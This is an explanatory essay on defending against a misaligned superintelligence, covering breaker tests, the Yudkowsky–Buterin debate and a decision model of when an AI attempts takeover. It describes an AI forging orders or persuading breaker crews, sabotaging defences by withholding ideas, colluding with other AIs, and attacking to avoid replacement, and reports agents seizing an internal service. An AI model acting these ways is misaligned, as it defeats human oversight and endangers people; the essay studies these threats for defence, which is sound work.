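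Any measure of harm to people has to include harm from the response as well as from the AI. Nobody can ethically cut off a city's electricity for a month to measure that harm, and even short blackouts can kill. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, most people had it back within a day, but a family of three in north-western Spain died from generator fumes.

The measures can also conflict. Cutting off an entire region may contain an AI faster than searching for the affected buildings, but it harms more people. A drill that reports only containment time would make cutting off the region look like the better method.

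### What 100 successes can prove

Suppose engineers test an emergency power cut-off 100 times and it works every time. It may still fail quite often. If it has a probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all 100 is:

(1 − p)^100

If p is 1 per cent, the cut-off has a 37 per cent chance of a perfect record. If p is 3 per cent, the chance is still almost 5 per cent. Statisticians find the usual upper bound by setting the formula equal to 0.05:

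p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The engineers can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the cut-off fails no more than about 3 per cent of the time. If 50 data centres each had a cut-off that failed 3 per cent of the time, independently of the others, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one cut-off failed in an emergency. To bring the upper bound down to 0.1 per cent, the engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

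The trials also have to resemble a real emergency. Testing a cut-off 100 times in calm conditions reveals little about how well it would work after a fire or with an untrained crew.

Even this limited assurance fails against an opponent that adapts. Suppose only one of 1,000 possible attacks on the cut-off works. Testers who pick an attack at random for each trial have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 100 trials. An AI that studies the device and finds the one weakness can succeed every time until somebody repairs it. The 3 per cent bound applies only to the mix of attacks that the testers chose, and the AI has no reason to choose the same mix.

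### Testing against an attacker that does not exist

Current AI models can serve as test attackers, but nobody can test a defence against a superintelligence. A far more capable model might break a defence that current models failed to break, and a misaligned model might fail on purpose.

Security engineers have a partial answer, because they often have to plan for attackers they cannot hire as testers. They choose which powers to give the attacker, without asking how a real one would get them, and check whether the safeguard still works. CISA's testers did this when they started inside the water utility's network, and DARPA did it when it gave hackers control of the helicopter's camera computer. Vermeer and Heitzenrater extend the method to a superintelligence. Gruetzemacher, who builds on their work, writes that "we do not need to outsmart a superintelligent system" if safeguards rest on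 physical and mathematical limits it cannot get round.

Engineers testing a manual breaker at a data centre, for example, assume the AI has one capability after another and look for any part of the defence that depends on outwitting it.

| Power granted to the AI | Could it defeat the breaker? | How people can check |
|---|---|---|
| It controls every computer on the site | Not if the breaker is purely mechanical | Inspect the wiring, then open the breaker with the control system switched off |
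| It can start the backup generators | Yes, unless the crew can stop those too | Cut every supply in a drill and look for servers that are still running |
| It can read and forge every message | Yes, if the crew obeys a false order to stand down | Send false orders during a drill |
| It can persuade the person at the breaker | Yes | Test with the best persuaders available, though a better one may succeed |

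People can test the defences in the first two rows without an intelligent opponent, because electricity follows the same laws whoever is attacking. If the crew in the third row is told to ignore messages and act only on a signal that the AI cannot forge, testers can check whether it follows that procedure. The last defence still depends on a person's judgement. Engineers can reduce the risk by letting any of several people open the breaker, but they cannot prove that the AI would fail to persuade all of them.

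This kind of test can also miss attacks that use a power missing from the list. Before human researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors, a careful engineer could have assumed that an attacker could run any program on a shared processor and still wrongly concluded that another program's secrets were safe.

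## Do non-learning tools change who would win?

If an AI needs only one way past the defences, an attack that no tester thought of could decide the conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI expect a superintelligence to find such an attack, so in their view no collection of locks, breakers and respirators would save people. Vitalik Buterin argues, in his response to *AI 2027*, that technology powerful enough to make an AI so dangerous would also make the defences much better. That raises the problem of who would build them. It also matters whether an AI that could probably win would think the attempt worth the risk.

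### Is one open route enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the sixth chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title "We'd Lose". Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. A superintelligence would be far better than people at finding ways to reach its goals.
2. It could take control in many different ways, and people cannot list them all in advance.
3. Defences block only the ways that people have thought of.
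4. The AI needs only one way that works.

They illustrate the first premise with chess in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website. Anyone who plays the chess program Stockfish can predict that it will win, but not which moves it will make. If they are right, an engineer's inability to imagine how an AI would get past a lock is poor evidence that the lock is safe.

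But Stockfish starts each game with the same pieces as its opponent. If it had only a king, it could not win however well it played, because a king alone cannot give checkmate. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that intelligence does not matter in a situation with no winning move. Decrypting a message protected by a properly used one-time pad is a real example. The article compares such situations to the Kobayashi Maru, a *Star Trek* training exercise designed to be unwinnable. However, Captain Kirk beats the exercise by secretly reprogramming the simulator, and people who doubt that anyone could confine a superintelligence expect it to do something similar.

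The third premise is the weakest, because a tool can block plans that nobody has imagined if all of them depend on the same thing. Suppose there are 50 separate ways to take control, and people have a 90 per cent chance of blocking each one, independently of the others. Their chance of blocking all 50 is:

0.9^50 ≈ 0.005

Now suppose that all 50 plans need electricity at one data centre, and people have a 90 per cent chance of cutting it off. They then have a 90 per cent chance of stopping every plan, including those they never thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a flat "No" when asked whether people could exploit an AI's critical weakness. That seems too strong for an AI that still runs in one building, but much more plausible for one that has spread to several continents.

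Some tools work against unknown threats only if people know when to use them. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical book review in The Argument, describes the book's example of how an AI might defeat humanity. The AI releases a highly contagious virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, and people then turn to the AI for cures. Respirators could block such a virus, but few people would wear one for what looked like a cold. Filters and lamps that run all the time would slow it without anyone having to recognise the danger. The review notes that this scenario is only one possibility, so a defence against it would not refute the wider argument.

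Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would use the tools they have. Their short answer to whether developers could keep an AI in a box is "They won't." They argue in *Can we just pull the plug?* that companies are reluctant to switch off data centres that earn them money, and that companies that saw AI models planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each incident. OpenAI's conduct in July 2026 partly supports them. It resumed testing two days after it found that agents had taken over an internal service, but it shut the models down after the attack on Hugging Face.

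In a series of essays he has since replaced, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith called it worryingly plausible but not obviously true that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent agent. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, an essay in his newer series, argues that securing the world against a superintelligence will probably require superhuman help, unless defence starts with some large advantage. RAND's hypothesis about safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits implies that defence has such an advantage in some places. If so, people could secure those places without a superintelligence of their own, but they would still need help everywhere else.

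### Would defences advance too?

Buterin accepts for the sake of argument that AI will advance as fast as *AI 2027* predicts, though he personally expects it to take longer. His case then runs as follows:

1. Technology that gives one AI enormous destructive power would also allow much better defences.
2. Other people and other AI systems would have access to much of that technology.
3. They would use it before the leading AI attacked.

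He objects that only one side improves in *AI 2027*. In its pessimistic ending, medicine advances enormously, but people's defences barely change. For the same reason, he doubts that a pandemic would kill everyone.

Buterin makes a similar case about software. He thinks attackers would benefit at first if they alone had a superintelligent bug finder, but once everyone had one, developers would find the bugs before releasing their programs. He expects some bugs to remain, because people often struggle to say exactly what they want a program to do, and because companies will keep putting less effort into software where security is not critical. He does not think either reason applies to the systems that keep people alive.

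Buterin's evidence for this is a falling trend in the number of bugs per thousand lines of well-made code, which he took from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. This is weak support because the trend covers only software written with the best security techniques, and attackers look for the least secure software. He has a better argument from the scenario itself, in which 100 million superintelligent copies think 2,400 times as fast as people. If even they could not write software without dangerous flaws, he says, superintelligence must be less powerful than the scenario assumes.

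Most of what he wants them to build would be non-learning tools, such as verified programs, air filters, ultraviolet lamps and hardware that people can inspect. He prefers to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting down the wolves, because a system that watches everyone to catch attackers would be very valuable to an AI that took it over. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where people have the choice. But he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they cannot protect everyone with body armour. He thinks the same is true of superintelligence, and that the world can tolerate some misaligned AI systems only if the most powerful ones are trustworthy.

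### Defences that never get built

In July 2025 Kokotajlo reposted Buterin's essay to the forum LessWrong and replied to it point by point, and other researchers joined in. They objected mainly to Buterin's second premise, because in *AI 2027* the 100 million tireless programmers who could repair the world's software all work for the AI that wants to take over.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the best AI systems would belong to one coalition and would supply all the advanced defences. If a defence would hinder a takeover, these systems could produce a poor version of it or not invent it at all. Kokotajlo expects such an AI to also fund many impressive defensive projects but omit the ones that would work.

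Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suggested a way to catch an AI that withholds good ideas for defences. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts separately draw up their own list of 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that was missing from the AI's list, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI to stop holding back. Davidson doubted that a company would go to so much trouble, and was unsure how much it would help.

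A missing idea is hard to interpret because honest advisers leave things out too. Suppose staff initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that their AI is sabotaging them. A saboteur would leave out a particular important defence 90 per cent of the time, while an honest AI that simply disagreed with the experts would do so 30 per cent of the time. After one omission, the probability of sabotage is:

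(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

Few companies would shut down their most valuable product over a 25 per cent suspicion of sabotage. Three omissions of good ideas from the list, if independent, would raise that suspicion to 75 per cent. A careful saboteur could avoid this by listing every good idea and then making slow progress on a few of them.

Kokotajlo compared the staff's position to the public's view of OpenAI. Many people do not want the company to gain unaccountable power, and experts could easily list reforms that it has not made. But people cannot agree on whether this shows bad intentions or an ordinary difference of opinion. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, replied that a company has far more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI, so its staff could have a substantial effect if they all distrusted the AI. Kokotajlo accepted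 this, as he had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted the AI and only a few junior employees did not.

Demski's objection applies least to tools that already exist. A future AI cannot have sabotaged the design of a mechanical circuit breaker or of a rubber respirator that factories have made for decades, though it could still persuade a government not to order them. These tools are also simple enough that people can notice a poor version. One commenter, Viliam, imagined an AI inventing a filter that stops every virus except the one it plans to release. An ordinary fibre filter would be very hard to design this way, because it catches particles mainly according to their size and how they move through the air. Laboratories test such filters with particles close to the size that gets through most easily, and they don't need the AI's help.

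More complicated tools are harder to check. Thane Ruthenis, who also took part in the discussion, argued that even if people demanded mathematically verifiable tools from a superintelligence, it would exploit bugs in the software that checks proofs or make people misunderstand what the tools did. A small proof checker that experts read before the AI existed leaves little room for such bugs, though people could still misread the specification. Even so, people have much more reason to trust a verified power controller from an untrusted AI than a new vaccine from the same AI.

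### Can defenders be six months behind?

If the leading AI is misaligned, people might turn to a trustworthy one from another company, but Kokotajlo fears that the trustworthy AI would be too far behind. He thinks a six-month lead would probably be enough to win, because a more powerful AI could find an attack that its rival had not considered, or could undermine the rival's defences. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But he expects a company that takes the time to make its AI trustworthy to fall more than three months behind.

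Davidson replied that a delay of six months seems acceptable if both a takeover and the defences against it require physical equipment that takes years to install. Suppose each side needs T years to finish its preparations, works at a steady pace, and the defender starts half a year late. When the attacker is ready, the defender has completed this share of the work:

(T − 0.5) / T

The defender is 87.5 per cent finished if T is four years and half finished if T is one year, but has not started if T is six months. Davidson's argument therefore works against an AI that must first build an army of robots, but not against one that can win within weeks by hacking existing machines.

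An unfinished defence is also more useful against some threats than others. If 87.5 per cent of essential workers have respirators, most essential workers can keep working through an epidemic, but a company that has repaired 87.5 per cent of the flaws in its software may still be attacked through one of the rest. Non-learning tools can be deployed earlier than any defence that depends on advanced AI, because people already know how to make them. For example, a government could install manual breakers and store respirators in 2027 without waiting for a trustworthy AI to be developed.

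The race may not be this steady. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin raises a worst case in which one group makes a sudden leap, perhaps to nanotechnology or to a hundred times as much computing power. That group might then find all the other improvements before anyone else. A six-month lag would no longer mean that rivals were close behind, because those six months would include the leap.

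Having many companies near the frontier of AI development might not help much either. Demski pointed out that even hundreds of them would train their models with similar methods on similar data, so the models could all share the same faults. Finnveden added that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow people and divide the gains.

Davidson asked why an AI should not make a deal with people instead. An AI that did so could expose all the others. People can also offer contracts backed by courts, while an AI that plans to break the law has little reason to trust its co-conspirators. Finnveden supported such offers but did not expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. If the AI systems were far more intelligent than people, people might be unable to tell which systems were telling the truth. Ruthenis thought no real deal was possible, because people could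 not enforce it once the AI stopped needing them.

Fixed tools such as circuit breakers have one clear advantage, which is that they can't be bribed to collude. A government that relies on five AI systems to keep one another in check loses all five defences if the systems agree to cooperate.

### When is a takeover worth attempting?

An imperfect defence can still prevent an attack if it makes the AI decide not to try. Carlsmith describes the AI as comparing its best option for going rogue with its best option for cooperating. He argues that people can change this decision, even for a superintelligence, by making going rogue less likely to succeed, even if they cannot block every route.

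A simple model shows when this works. Let S be the value the AI places on a successful takeover, F the value it places on a failed one, and B the value it places on behaving well. If its chance of success is p, it attempts a takeover only if:

p × S + (1 − p) × F > B

Rearranging gives the lowest chance of success that it will accept:

p > (B − F) / (S − F)

Suppose S is 100 and F is 0. If the AI is fairly content with behaving well, so that B is 60, it will attack only if its chance of success is above 0.6. Defences that cut that chance from 0.8 to 0.5 would stop it from attacking. If B is only 5, the AI needs a chance above 0.05, so it would attack despite the same defences.

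| Value of behaving well (B) | Value of failure (F) | Chance the AI needs | Attacks if its chance is 0.8? | Attacks if its chance is 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 0.90 | No | No |
| 60 | 0 | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | −50 | 0.37 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | −150 | 0.62 | Yes | No |

The defences change the AI's decision only when the threshold lies between its old chance of winning and its new one. In the first row they are unnecessary. In the third they do not deter the AI, but they would still matter a great deal to everyone else because they cut its chance of winning from 80 to 50 per cent.

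The table also gives two other ways to deter an AI. People could make failure worse for it, as in the last two rows, but only a severe penalty would affect an AI with so little to lose. Carlsmith is very wary of such threats for moral and practical reasons. He prefers to make cooperation more attractive, for example by giving AI systems legal protections or something else they want. This requires the least from people when the AI gets most of what it wants from a small amount of resources. The AI also has to believe the offer, and people have already made false offers to AI systems in experiments.

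Rewards and defences work well together. In the third row, defences alone would have to push the AI's chance below 5 per cent. If people could raise B from 5 to 40, defences would only have to push that chance below 40 per cent, which is a much more realistic aim for breakers, air gaps and approval rules.

Strict confinement can instead make an attack more likely. Suppose the defences that cut the AI's chance from 0.8 to 0.5 also make its existence less worthwhile by its own standards, so B falls from 60 to 40. The threshold then drops from 0.6 to 0.4, and the AI attacks because its chance of 0.5 is now above the threshold. Tools that protect the outside world, such as respirators and better locks on laboratories, avoid this problem because they do not restrict an AI that is behaving well.

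All this assumes that the AI weighs probabilities as the formula describes, has no scruples that would rule out a takeover, chooses only once, and knows its chances of winning. In reality, its decision depends on what it believes its chances are. An AI that needs a 0.6 chance of winning will attack if it believes it has 0.7, even if its real chance is 0.5, and it will win half the time. A secret defence might stop the attack but cannot deter it, so governments have some reason to publicise their defences, even though that also gives the AI information to study.

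The AI's chance of winning also depends on its best plan. If it has a 0.8 chance of winning through cyberattacks and a 0.7 chance of winning with a pathogen, perfect software security reduces its chance only to 0.7. An AI that needs at least a 0.6 chance to attack would switch to the pathogen. Buterin hopes that many partial defences together will defeat every plan, which is harder than defeating any one of them.

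Finally, the model includes only one AI. If 20 AI systems each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wanting a takeover so badly that no realistic defence would deter them, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Systems that wanted a takeover might also recruit others. Carlsmith warns that a group of rogue AI systems could compete with people for the support of an undecided one, so people would have to offer it more to cooperate.

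### Who benefits from delay?

Even an AI that is certain to attack may have to wait for its chance. People can also delay the development of superintelligence. Buterin thinks it would be safer for superintelligence to arrive in ten years than in three, and safer still in thirty. Kokotajlo agrees that a later arrival would leave more time to develop and install defences.

The difference between three years and ten is large compared with the time many defences need. American agencies have until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption. If a superintelligence arrived three years after late 2026, less than half of the time from then to the deadline would have passed. If it arrived after ten years, the move would be complete, provided the agencies had met their deadline.

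But people gain only if they use the time. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had prepared for AI-induced psychosis by building an AI to talk people out of it before the problem appeared. He also pointed out that even after Covid-19, governments neither stopped laboratories from making viruses more dangerous nor invested heavily in defences. On this view, ten extra years might produce very little until a disaster happened. His examples are a fair warning, but some countries do prepare before a disaster. Finland and Switzerland spent decades building shelters for a nuclear war that has not happened.

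Whether a misaligned AI gains from waiting depends on what happens in the meantime. An AI that people trust can wait while they build robots, connect factories and hand over more decisions. Suppose it has a 0.5 chance of success and will attack once that chance reaches 0.6. If new robots add 0.04 each year and better defences subtract 0.01, it will attack in a little over three years. If the defences subtract 0.05 instead, its chance falls every year. A government that pays for defences while companies automate everything as fast as they can may therefore only postpone the attack.

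An AI may attack because its chance of winning is shrinking. If it expects its owners to replace it next month with a model that has different aims, it has little reason to wait and may prefer a poor chance now to none later. People could reduce this incentive by promising to store the weights of old models instead of deleting them. Carlsmith suggests saving copies so that developers can later work out what the AI wanted and reward it for cooperating. The copies would have to stay offline so that a rogue AI couldn't reach them.

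Once a conflict has begun, a few days' delay can matter more than years did before it. Suppose an AI is still in one data centre, and responders need an average of three days to find and disconnect it, with the same chance of finishing in each hour they are still working. A barrier that delays the AI for one day gives them a 28 per cent chance of finishing in time. A three-day delay gives them 63 per cent, and a week gives them 90 per cent. If the AI already has a copy somewhere else, a week's delay may help the AI more than the responders.

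Delaying superintelligence also harms people it might have helped. About 10 million people die of cancer each year. If a safe superintelligence would have cured it, each year of delay could lead to up to that many deaths. But if a year's delay reduced the risk of everyone dying by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive. Delay is worth it on those figures, but the people it harms are mostly already ill, while those who gain most are young or not yet born.

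Buterin thinks the least intrusive way to gain time is probably a treaty that limits the most advanced computer hardware. Enforcing it would require tamper-resistant chips and inspection methods, which would also help protect hospitals and power stations from attack. He warns that armed forces will push hard for an exemption. If they got one, the treaty would slow civilian researchers while the most dangerous projects continued.
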